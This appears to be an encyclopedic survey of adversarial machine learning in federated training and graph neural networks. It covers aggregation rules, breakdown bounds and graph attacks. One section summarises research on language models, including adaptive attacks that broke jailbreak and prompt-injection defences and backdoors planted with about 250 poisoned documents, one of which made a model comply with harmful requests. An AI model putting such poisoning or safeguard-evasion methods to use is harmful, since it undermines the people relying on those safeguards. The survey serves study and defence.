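# Adversarial vulnerability in distributed training and graph neural networks

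## Adversarial inputs, training across many devices, and learning on graphs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. Much of the field has studied the case where one organisation collects a dataset, trains a model on it and then lets other people send the model inputs. In federated learning, by contrast, many phones or computers keep their own data and train one model together. A graph neural network (GNN) learns from a set of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and classifies each item partly by its neighbours. An attacker may control some of the devices, items or links. Researchers have asked whether the vulnerability to attack known from ordinary models also appears in these settings, and how severe it is.

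### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an altered picture of a panda can look identical to the original, yet the model no longer labels it "panda". Security researchers also call this an evasion attack.

A formal definition needs a measure of error and a limit on the change. Let x be the input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the model's answer is far from y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attack as the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

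max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S

The set S defines which changes the attacker may make. For images, a common choice is to let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. In adversarial training, the corresponding defence, the trainer attacks the current model at each step and then trains it on the altered inputs. This makes the model more robust, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, takes more computing time, and leaves much of the vulnerability in place. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the best model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under a strong attack.

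A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and some input scores −1, a "no". An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the total, so all 10,000 together add 2 and move the score from −1 to +1. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.02, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so a model can classify noisy inputs correctly and still be vulnerable to an attack.

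Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε per input, the total moves by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

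They also argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to fail for the same reason, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic fully explains why linear models fail, but for deep networks it is better regarded as a good method for building attacks.

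Slightly before the linear argument appeared, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had found barely visible changes that made image networks fail on every sample they tried. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data, but the rate varied widely. Among six digit classifiers, images built against one caused error rates between 2% and 87% on another. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a substitute model, but it may not work on the target. Working independently, Biggio, Corona and colleagues evaded detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017). Their setting showed that a budget depends on the application. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot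 feasibly remove any, so a limit per pixel has no direct equivalent.

### Where the finding stood in 2025 and 2026

More than a decade of work on defences has not eliminated adversarial vulnerability. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models, some against jailbreaks (prompts that draw harmful answers out of a model) and others against prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, measured as the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

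The original evaluations relied on fixed lists of known attack prompts, or on generic automated attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large budget, so their figures show that someone can break these defences but give little indication of how often anyone will. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the evaluators tried hard to break that particular defence. This also applies to defences in federated learning and on graphs.

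Poisoning attacks instead corrupt what a model learns, so the damage is already in place when the model goes into use. One form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Earlier studies of poisoning in large language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an impractical amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began like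 an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack still worked even though that model saw over twenty times more clean text than the smallest one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, when they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly wore away a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

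Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the experiment did not include models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The result is still a problem for distributed training, where guarantees usually hold only up to a certain fraction of corrupted devices. Even one corrupted device in a thousand could easily hold 250 documents, which was enough to plant the behaviour in the experiment.

### Inputs, data and updates

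Adversarial examples and poisoned documents enter a system at different points. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Three kinds of control matter most for distributed training and graphs:

- Control of test-time inputs allows evasion. The model has finished training, and the attacker changes only what it receives.
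- Control of training data allows data poisoning. The attacker inserts or alters examples and leaves the training procedure alone.
- Control of the model itself allows model poisoning. In federated learning the attacker gets this control by sending malicious updates, the numbers through which each device reports what it has learned.

A backdoor spans two of these, because someone has to plant it during training and then present the trigger afterwards.

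Vassilev and colleagues also separate attacks by aim, which in federated learning affects how many devices an attacker must control. An attacker who wants to ruin the model's overall accuracy usually needs to control a large percentage of the devices. An attacker who wants errors on a few chosen inputs can instead have a compromised device inflate its update until that update dominates the result. Most backdoors planted through updates fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly.

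What an attacker can do also depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the model's outputs.

The taxonomy lists images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables as the most common kinds of data in this literature, but not graphs. The three points of entry still apply to them, although test-time inputs and training data are not clearly separate in a graph.

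### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard method for training across many devices, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are useful training data that people have good reason not to upload. A server coordinates the phones, and each round goes as follows.

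1. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen device splits its own data into small batches. For each batch it works out which direction of change in the parameters would lower the loss, and takes a small step that way. It may go through its data several times.
3. Each device sends its new parameters back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned parameters, giving a device more weight the more examples it holds. The average becomes the starting point of the next round.

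Suppose the model has a single parameter and the server picks three phones, with 100, 300 and 600 examples. They return the values 2, 3 and 4. The new parameter is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.5. For a real model, the server repeats this for every parameter.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two whole digit-recognition networks produced a bad model when the networks had started from different random values. When both started from the same values and trained on different data, the averaged model performed better than either one. Federated averaging sends every device the same starting model in each round. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a standard method in which devices report after every training step.

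The formula in step 4 is an aggregation rule, which combines many updates into one. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a device trained honestly, or trained at all. McMahan and colleagues mention devices that send corrupted updates among the practical problems of a deployed system, but treat them as beyond the scope of their work.

They did deal with heterogeneity, the degree to which honest devices hold different data. If one person photographs food and another photographs birds, their phones return different parameters even though neither is attacking, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

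### Training without a central server

Devices can also train without a server, which removes a central point of failure. In one scheme that *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2021) describes, each device takes one training step on its own data and then exchanges results with the devices it is linked to. Other schemes use several training steps and several exchanges per round. Information spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and no single party receives all the updates. Each device must therefore check its neighbours' messages itself, and it has only a few to compare.

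Pipeline parallelism divides the model across machines, whereas these schemes divide the data. Each layer of a neural network works on the output of the layer before it, so one machine holds the first few layers, a second holds the next few, and so on. Each machine passes its output forward to the next, and the machines then pass back the corrections that each layer needs to learn. Every example goes through every machine. If the system keeps only one copy of each group of layers, it can't detect a corrupted machine by comparing its output with another copy's, or overrule it by majority vote.

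### Two meanings of "node"

Papers on distributed training often call a participating computer a node, while papers on graphs use the word for a point in the data, such as one paper in a citation network. The term is even more ambiguous when devices train without a server, because the devices and their connections also form a graph. "A malicious node" could then mean a hostile computer or a fake entry in a dataset. Here, "device" or "machine" means a participant in training, and "graph node" means a point in a data graph.

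### One layer of message passing

A GNN starts with some features for each graph node, for instance which words a paper contains, and a list of links. Its basic operation is message passing, in which each graph node updates its description from those of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) sets out a general form that covers many earlier designs. Write h(v) for the current description of graph node v and e(v,u) for any information attached to the link between v and u. One layer does two things:

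message: m(v) = sum of M(h(v), h(u), e(v,u)) over all neighbours u of v

update: new h(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

Every graph node uses the same functions M and U, which are learned during training. After one layer, a graph node's description reflects its direct neighbours. After two layers, it also reflects their neighbours, and so on. To classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, a final function combines all the descriptions into one.

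A small example shows the effect of an attack. Suppose each paper is described by a single number for how close it seems to biology. A paper with the value 0.2 has three neighbours with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The layer takes the neighbours' average, 0.8, and averages that with the paper's own value to get 0.5. If an attacker then links the paper to another with the value 0, the neighbours' average drops to 0.6 and the result to 0.4, even though the paper's own value hasn't changed.

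### Why training and testing often share one graph

Graph models often have access to the test nodes during training, unlike models in most image benchmarks, which don't see the test images. The usual task is to complete a partly labelled graph. In a citation graph, for example, all the papers and citations are present from the start, but only a few papers have a subject label, and the model has to predict the rest. Since the unlabelled papers are connected to the labelled ones, it makes sense to use their features and links during training. Researchers call this the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, new nodes arrive after training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that many common benchmarks, including the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed, are transductive, and that work on robustness adopted this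 setting along with the data.

This complicates sorting attacks by when they happen. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), an early study of such attacks, notes that if the attacker alters the graph before training, the altered test data are also training data, so an attack on the test nodes becomes a poisoning attack.

A transductive test can become meaningless if the attacker alters the graph only after training. Gosch and colleagues prove this with a deliberately trivial defence that stores the clean graph during training and uses it in place of any altered version. This defence is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy, but it would be useless as soon as a new node appeared. They then showed that actual training can move towards the same solution. Much of the robustness reported in earlier work on adversarial training came from having the model guess labels for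 the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph and then learn from those guesses. *EvA* (2025) raises the same concern about a false sense of robustness, so the problem persisted two years later. Good results from a transductive test are therefore suspect until an inductive test confirms them.

### Why the answer is not obvious

There are good reasons to expect both settings to be vulnerable. An attacker who owns a device in federated learning has far more influence than one who can only send inputs to a finished model, because the owner chooses the device's training data and can return any numbers to the server. The server also sends the device the current parameters each time it selects it, which gives the attacker most of what a white-box attack requires. On a graph of user accounts, anyone who can create an account or a link can change what the model computes for other people's accounts, and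 in a model with several layers the effect reaches accounts several links away.

Both settings also combine many contributions, most of them honest, which changes the constraints on an attacker. In the linear example, the attacker changed all 10,000 inputs slightly. A malicious device controls only its own update but can change it by any amount. A single extreme value can shift a plain average arbitrarily far, but other aggregation rules are much more robust. For example, the median of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 1,000 is still 3. The original finding about images and the pessimism that came with it therefore do not carry over directly to these settings.

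How much the honest contributions help depends on how many there are and how closely they agree. If honest devices differ widely, an attacker can stay within their normal spread and push slightly in the same direction every round, much as the small changes in the linear example all pushed the same way. On a graph, the effect of an added link depends on the number of neighbours. The added link in the toy example moved the result by 0.1. If the paper had had 300 neighbours with the same average, the link would have moved it by little more than 0.001.

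Real graphs tend to look more like the first case. In Cora-ML, a citation network that researchers often use for these tests, a graph node has 5.68 links on average. A limit of 5% of all links allows 798 changes. Gosch and colleagues object that an attacker who can make these changes anywhere can completely rewrite a chosen neighbourhood, and they add a separate limit for each graph node. Whether a GNN looks fragile can depend on how the changes are limited as much as on the model.

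Combining updates may also do nothing about the oldest problem, altered inputs. Once a thousand phones have trained a model together, someone can still show it an altered picture of a panda, as they could with any other model. An aggregation rule that filters out hostile updates does not directly affect how the finished model responds to that picture.

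## Proofs about training with corrupted devices

The model of the attacker in theoretical work on malicious participants in training comes from distributed computing. A Byzantine device is one that may send anything, either because an attacker controls it or because it has malfunctioned. In most of the proofs, Byzantine devices can also cooperate, see what the honest devices send and know which aggregation rule the server uses. A guarantee against such powerful devices also covers weaker ones, but a proof that an attack succeeds does not show that anyone could carry it out in practice.

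Most of the proofs also use a simpler version of federated averaging, in which every device sends a gradient each round. The gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise that device's loss fastest. The server combines the gradients into one and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The goal is to minimise the average loss of the honest devices, although the server does not know which ones are honest.

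### One device can control an average

A single Byzantine device can make the average of the updates equal any value the attacker chooses, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose nine honest devices send 1 and a tenth device sends −19. The average is −1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The median of the ten values is still 1.

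The proof is that an attacker who wants the average of n updates to be U can send nU − A, where A is the sum of the other updates. Here that is 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The same method works for any weighted average, including the one in federated averaging. The attacker must know A to hit U exactly, but can do damage without knowing it, because a large enough update will outweigh the honest ones.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

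A server that uses the median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine devices. With the ten updates above and f = 1, it discards −19 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight values average 1. The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them.

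Blanchard and colleagues proposed a different rule, Krum, which selects one of the submitted updates. Two cooperating attackers can defeat the simpler rule of selecting the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest devices send 1, one attacker sends −98 and the other sends −10. The sum is 9,922 for each honest update and only 8,712 for −10, so the server selects −10. The −98 pulls the average of all ten updates to −10, which is exactly the value the other attacker sent.

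Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. The server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 10 and f is 2, so six neighbours count. Each honest update has seven identical neighbours, so its score is 0, while the score for −10 is 6 × 121 = 726.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction if there are more than 2f + 2 devices, the honest devices all draw their data from the same source, and the true gradient is large compared with the random noise in each device's estimate of it. For ten devices with two attackers, their formula requires the gradient to be more than six times the size of the noise. Devices can reduce the noise by using larger batches of data. But *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that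 the gradient condition becomes less likely to hold as training succeeds, because gradients shrink towards zero as a model approaches its best parameters.

### A common condition for aggregation rules

The median can also fail while giving an answer that looks reasonable. In an example from *Fall of Empires*, three honest devices send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. This is within the range of the honest updates but has the wrong sign, so the server would take a step that raises the loss.

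The possible error of a robust rule therefore depends on how widely the honest updates spread. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced a definition that makes this precise and covers all the rules above. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over all i in S

where x̄ is the average of the updates in S. The left side is the rule's squared error if S is the honest group, and the right side is κ times the variance of that group. The condition must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which group is honest. If all the honest updates are identical, the variance is zero and the rule must return exactly the right answer.

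A smaller κ (kappa) means a better rule. In the example with five devices, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the honest variance is about 0.027, so the median needs a κ of at least 1.5 to satisfy the condition. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 2 for five devices with two attackers.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the values that earlier work proved for the common rules. The last column of the table gives these values for 20 devices with two attackers.

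| Rule | Proved upper bound on κ | n = 20, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 |
| Median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.75 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 |

These figures are worst-case bounds and do not rank the rules by how well they work. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports that in practice the median often did better than Krum and the geometric median did better than both.

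All four rules have a κ well above the lowest possible value. *Fixing by Mixing* narrows the gap by using nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it before applying the rule. This brings κ down to the same order as the lower limit when there are many devices, but with few devices the constants in the proof cancel the gain. With 1,000 devices and 10 attackers, the bound for Krum falls from about 6.1 to 0.6, but with 20 devices and two attackers it rises from 6.75 to about 6.9.

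### Why half is the limit

The lower limit f/(n − 2f) grows without bound as the attackers approach half of the devices. At half, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee. Suppose five of ten devices send updates that pull a parameter towards 0, and the other five send updates that pull it towards 100. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 100 if the other five are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make this error arbitrarily large.

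The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted devices beyond which a method has no guarantee. The argument above shows that it cannot exceed one half, but does not establish whether a method can reach that limit. When honest devices hold different data, no method can reach it in general.

### Honest minorities and the error that remains

With heterogeneous data, robust rules can fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with an odd number of honest devices, where about half send −1 and the rest send +1. The true average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1 or +1.

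The same thing happened when they trained a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They split the data among 20 honest devices by digit and made each successive digit rarer. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.90% for Krum, 82.60% for the geometric median and 80.36% for the median. The models trained with the three robust rules had in effect learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. An attacker can exploit this weakness just by copying one honest device in every round, so that its data count too heavily.

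Their remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ from one another less than single updates do, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* emphasises that, with s members in each group, bucketing can multiply the attackers' share by s in the worst case. With 20 devices, three attackers and groups of two, up to three of the ten averages may be corrupt.

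No remedy can remove the problem entirely, because an honest minority can look exactly like a group of attackers. Suppose there are ten devices, at most two of them Byzantine. Two devices send updates that favour the value 8 for some parameter, and the other eight favour 0. If the two are attackers, the right answer is 0. But they may be honest, and two of the other eight may be attackers posing as members of the majority. Then six honest devices favour 0 and two favour 8, so the right answer is their average, 2. The server cannot distinguish these cases. Its safest answer is 1, which is wrong by 1 either way, and neither more rounds of training nor a better aggregation rule would reduce that error.

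The general lower bounds rest on this kind of argument. Let G² be a limit on the variance of the honest devices' gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that on some problems every algorithm leaves an error of order (f/n) × G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a version with an explicit constant. When G² is the only limit on heterogeneity, the squared gradient that remains can be as large as

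¼ × f/(n − 2f) × G²

whatever the algorithm. In the example with ten devices, suppose each device's loss is half the squared distance from its favoured value. Then G² is 12 and the formula gives ¼ × 2/6 × 12 = 1, which matches the error of the safest answer.

Allouah and colleagues also showed that a fixed limit G² is unrealistic even for fitting a straight line. In their counterexample, one device's gradient equals the parameter θ and the other's is always 0. The variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore allow the variance to grow with the size of the average honest gradient:

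variance of honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (size of the average honest gradient)²

G describes the disagreement that remains at the best shared parameters, and B describes how quickly the disagreement grows as the parameters move away from that point. The counterexample satisfies this condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

Under this condition, the breakdown point is at most 1/(2 + B²) instead of one half. It is one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2. Below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error is of order

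f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

With two attackers among 20 devices, the factor multiplying G² is 1/8 when B² is 0 and 1/4 when B² is 4. No guarantee is possible when B² reaches 8.

The proof again compares two cases that look identical to the server, but it makes the loss of most honest devices nearly flat in the parameter, so these devices have little influence on the honest optimum. The outcome then depends on two small groups of equal size, one honest and one hostile, whose losses pull the parameter strongly in opposite directions. This recreates the deadlock that occurs when half of all devices are hostile, but with far fewer attackers.

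Allouah and colleagues also observed an early breakdown in practice. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest devices, each holding images of only one digit, and one to nine attackers that reversed the sign of their updates. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, all failed once the attackers exceeded a quarter of the devices. The experiment supports the prediction that heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula because they could only estimate G and B for this task.

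They also proved that gradient descent with a robust rule can come close to these limits. If κB² is below 1, its error settles at or below a bound of order κG²/(1 − κB²). *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) extended the analysis to devices that compute each gradient on a small random batch of data. Random sampling makes honest updates differ even when the devices' data do not, which adds a second term to the bound. Devices can remove that term by sending a running average of their recent gradients, a technique called momentum. Ruan and colleagues proved that none of the step sizes or momentum settings in their analysis can eliminate the term from heterogeneity.

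The floor can depend heavily on the quality of the aggregation rule. For 20 devices with two attackers and B = 1, the lowest possible κ of 0.125 gives a floor of about 0.14 × G², ignoring constants. The proved κ of 0.84 for the trimmed mean gives 5.4 × G². The trimmed mean may do better in practice, because Ruan and colleagues proved their lower bound using an artificial rule that errs in the same direction every round by as much as κ allows. Their result limits what can be guaranteed from κ alone.

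However, their experiments showed a persistent gap between robust rules with momentum and averaging over the honest devices alone. With 17 devices holding very different MNIST data, the robust rules did worse both with four attackers and with none. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives guarantees with the same kind of floor for Muon, a newer training method that has worked well for large language models.

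### Guessing the number of attackers

The trimmed mean and Krum both require the server to choose f in advance, which in practice means guessing. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when the guess, f′, is wrong. If f′ is too low, training can diverge, meaning that the error grows without limit. For example, suppose two of 20 devices are Byzantine and a server using the trimmed mean removes only one value from each end. If both attackers send the same enormous number, one copy remains after trimming and dominates the average.

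If f′ is too high, training remains stable but the error floor rises. It is of order

f′ × G²/(n − f − f′)

For n = 20 and f = 2, correctly guessing f′ = 2 gives 2/16 = 0.125 times G². Guessing f′ = 8 gives 8/10 = 0.8 times G², which is 6.4 times as much, although the number of attackers is the same.

This is because a rule designed to withstand eight attackers must be able to disregard any eight devices. Suppose eight honest devices send −1, while the other ten honest devices and the two attackers send 0. Twelve updates agree, and the remaining eight could all be attacks, so the (f′, κ)-robust condition forces the rule to return exactly 0. The honest average is −8/18, or about −0.44, so the squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates is exactly 0.8. The attackers did not need to send anything unusual, because the rule discarded the honest minority.

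Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 devices and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, where picking a class at random gives 10% accuracy. When four devices sent random noise and the server assumed three, accuracy was between 11% and 26%, depending on how much the data differed between devices. With the correct estimate, it was between 55% and 76%. Overestimating the number of attackers reduced accuracy more when the devices' data was less similar. With no attackers, raising the estimate from zero to seven reduced accuracy from 66% to 43% on the most heterogeneous data, but only from 80% to 78% on the least heterogeneous.

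### Corrupt updates and corrupt data

A device that only poisons its data still runs the training procedure correctly, so it might seem much less dangerous than a Byzantine device, which can send arbitrary updates. The difference matters for defence because an operator may be able to secure the training software on a device but not the data its owner feeds it. A Byzantine device can carry out any data-poisoning attack by training on the poisoned data. It is less obvious whether poisoned data can achieve everything that arbitrary updates can.

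Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the two kinds of attack are equivalent under certain conditions. The proof applies to personalised federated learning, in which devices learn their own models as well as shared parameters. It also requires the system to be "probably approximately correct", which roughly means that a participant who supplies enough data will very likely get a model that fits them.

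An attacker can exploit this reliability. In the proof described in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), the attacker chooses a target model, generates random inputs and labels them with that model's outputs. To teach the system a line with slope −5, for example, the attacker would generate values of x and label each one −5x. Attacks built this way succeeded against linear regression and classification. It also follows that known impossibility results about Byzantine devices apply to data poisoning when the data are highly heterogeneous.

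Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) nevertheless proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that arbitrary updates can do more harm to generalisation, a model's ability to do as well on new examples as on its training examples. They studied this through stability, which measures how much replacing one honest training example can change the model's loss. Their aggregation rule averages the n − f updates that agree best with one another.

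With this rule, data poisoning worsens stability by an amount of order f/(n − f). If at least a third of the devices are Byzantine, arbitrary updates can worsen it by an amount of order √(f/(n − 2f)). For 15 devices with seven attackers, the two expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6.

In the proof, the honest devices form two equal groups whose updates push training in opposite directions. The Byzantine devices choose updates that make the server discard one group. They also monitor what the honest devices send, so if a single honest example changes, they detect it and switch to values that send training in the opposite direction. Poisoners can't do this because they must choose their data before training starts. The loss function also limits how large an update their data can produce.

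The equivalence and the gap can both hold because they concern different algorithms and different kinds of harm. Boudou and colleagues note that the 2022 proof considers ordinary averaging, whereas theirs considers a robust rule. The equivalence concerns where an attacker can steer the model, and a well-chosen dataset can steer it as effectively as arbitrary numbers can. The gap concerns stability, or how strongly the result depends on one example, and an attacker who can react during training has an advantage in disrupting it.

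Later work by Farhadkhani and others, which Boudou and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. It found that the two threats do similar damage to the training loss even under robust aggregation. It also found that they cause similar error on new data, but only in a setting where honest devices draw fresh examples at every step instead of reusing a fixed dataset.

In a numerical test with 15 devices, Byzantine attacks caused more generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of the devices are Byzantine, however, Boudou and colleagues could not prove that the difference is more than a constant factor. They suggest using cryptographic proofs that each device computed its update from data it had committed to beforehand. These proofs would limit a Byzantine device to data poisoning, but would not prevent the poisoning.

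### What the theorems assume

The guarantees above concern the average loss of the honest devices. For neural networks, they ensure only that the gradient of this loss becomes small, which can also happen at poor parameters. A backdoor can leave the average loss almost unchanged, so a model can satisfy these bounds and still contain a backdoor like those that Souly and colleagues planted.

Many of the theorems also assume that every device takes part in every round. Federated averaging samples devices at random, so attackers may be over-represented in some rounds. If 10% of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks ten devices, at least half of them will be Byzantine in about one round in 600, and training often takes thousands of rounds. The server can sample more devices or use a rule that tolerates a larger fraction of attackers, but such a rule raises the error floor. The realistic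 fraction of attackers is a separate, empirical question.

The values of G and B are rarely known, so an operator usually cannot calculate the breakdown point of a real system. The theorems also assume a trustworthy server with no clean data. A server with a small trusted dataset could test each update on it, which may separate attackers from an honest minority when comparing updates cannot. The devices must also send comparable updates to the same model, so the theorems do not directly cover pipeline parallelism.

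Designers can add random noise so that nobody can work out what data a participant holds, but the noise also makes it harder to find the average of the honest participants' contributions. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* that combining privacy with resilience to corrupted devices creates an unavoidable error, which grows as the privacy guarantee becomes stricter.

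*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that a little noise makes generalisation worse, while a lot of noise improves it. Strong noise prevents attackers from detecting whether a particular example is in the training data, so they can't react to it.

### Networks without a server

Without a server, each device sees only its neighbours' updates, so the attackers' share of the whole network matters less than where they are. Two attackers among 1,000 devices make up 0.2% of the network, but if an honest device has three neighbours and two of them are the attackers, they supply two thirds of the updates it receives. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that honest devices form a majority of every neighbourhood.

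Even that may not be enough if the network has a bottleneck. For example, a network might have two groups of ten honest devices, with each device linked to all the others in its group. The groups are connected only through a 21st device, which is linked to all 20. If this device is Byzantine, attackers make up less than 5% of the network, and every honest device has nine honest neighbours and one hostile one. Yet the attacker controls everything that passes between the groups. If the groups hold different data, neither can learn from the other's data, whatever aggregation rule they use.

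Researchers describe bottlenecks with the spectral gap, a number that is large when information spreads quickly through a network and small when it spreads slowly. He and colleagues used it in 2022 to analyse ClippedGossip, a robust method for training without a server. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the fraction of Byzantine devices the method can tolerate depends on the spectral gap. Gaucher and colleagues have since studied breakdown points for robust gossip methods, in which neighbours repeatedly exchange and combine their models.

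In ClippedGossip, each device limits how far any neighbour can pull its model. Suppose a device has the value 1, allows a maximum difference of 0.5, and receives 1.2, 0.9 and −19 from its neighbours. It replaces −19 with 0.5, and the average of the four values, including its own, is 0.9. Without the limit, the average would be about −4. Rangwala and colleagues note that the method doesn't require knowing the fraction of attackers but does require a cautious limit. A tight limit also restricts honest neighbours whose data are unusual, so differences between devices' data cause difficulty here too.

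Other methods reject any neighbour whose model is too different from the device's own. This normally requires a device to download every neighbour's full model first. Rangwala and colleagues estimate that a device with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters would download 72 gigabytes per round. They propose that devices compare short numerical summaries of the models first and download only the models that pass. An attacker who knows how the summaries work can build a harmful model with a harmless-looking summary, so devices must commit to their models before learning how that round's summaries will be computed, and must check every model again after downloading it.

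## Proofs about graphs with corrupted nodes

A device that trains without a server averages its neighbours' models, and a simple GNN averages its neighbours' features. An attacker can exploit both in the same way. Suppose a graph node and its three neighbours all carry the value +1, and an attacker attaches k corrupted neighbours that carry −1. The average over the graph node and all its neighbours is then

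(4 − k)/(4 + k)

This reaches zero at k = 4 and turns negative at k = 5. For a node with 100 honest neighbours, it would take 102 corrupted ones to make the average negative. But an attacker who can use any value needs only one corrupted neighbour. If that neighbour carries −24, the average of the five values is −4, while their median is still +1. Plain averages of device updates also fail because a single extreme value can shift them.

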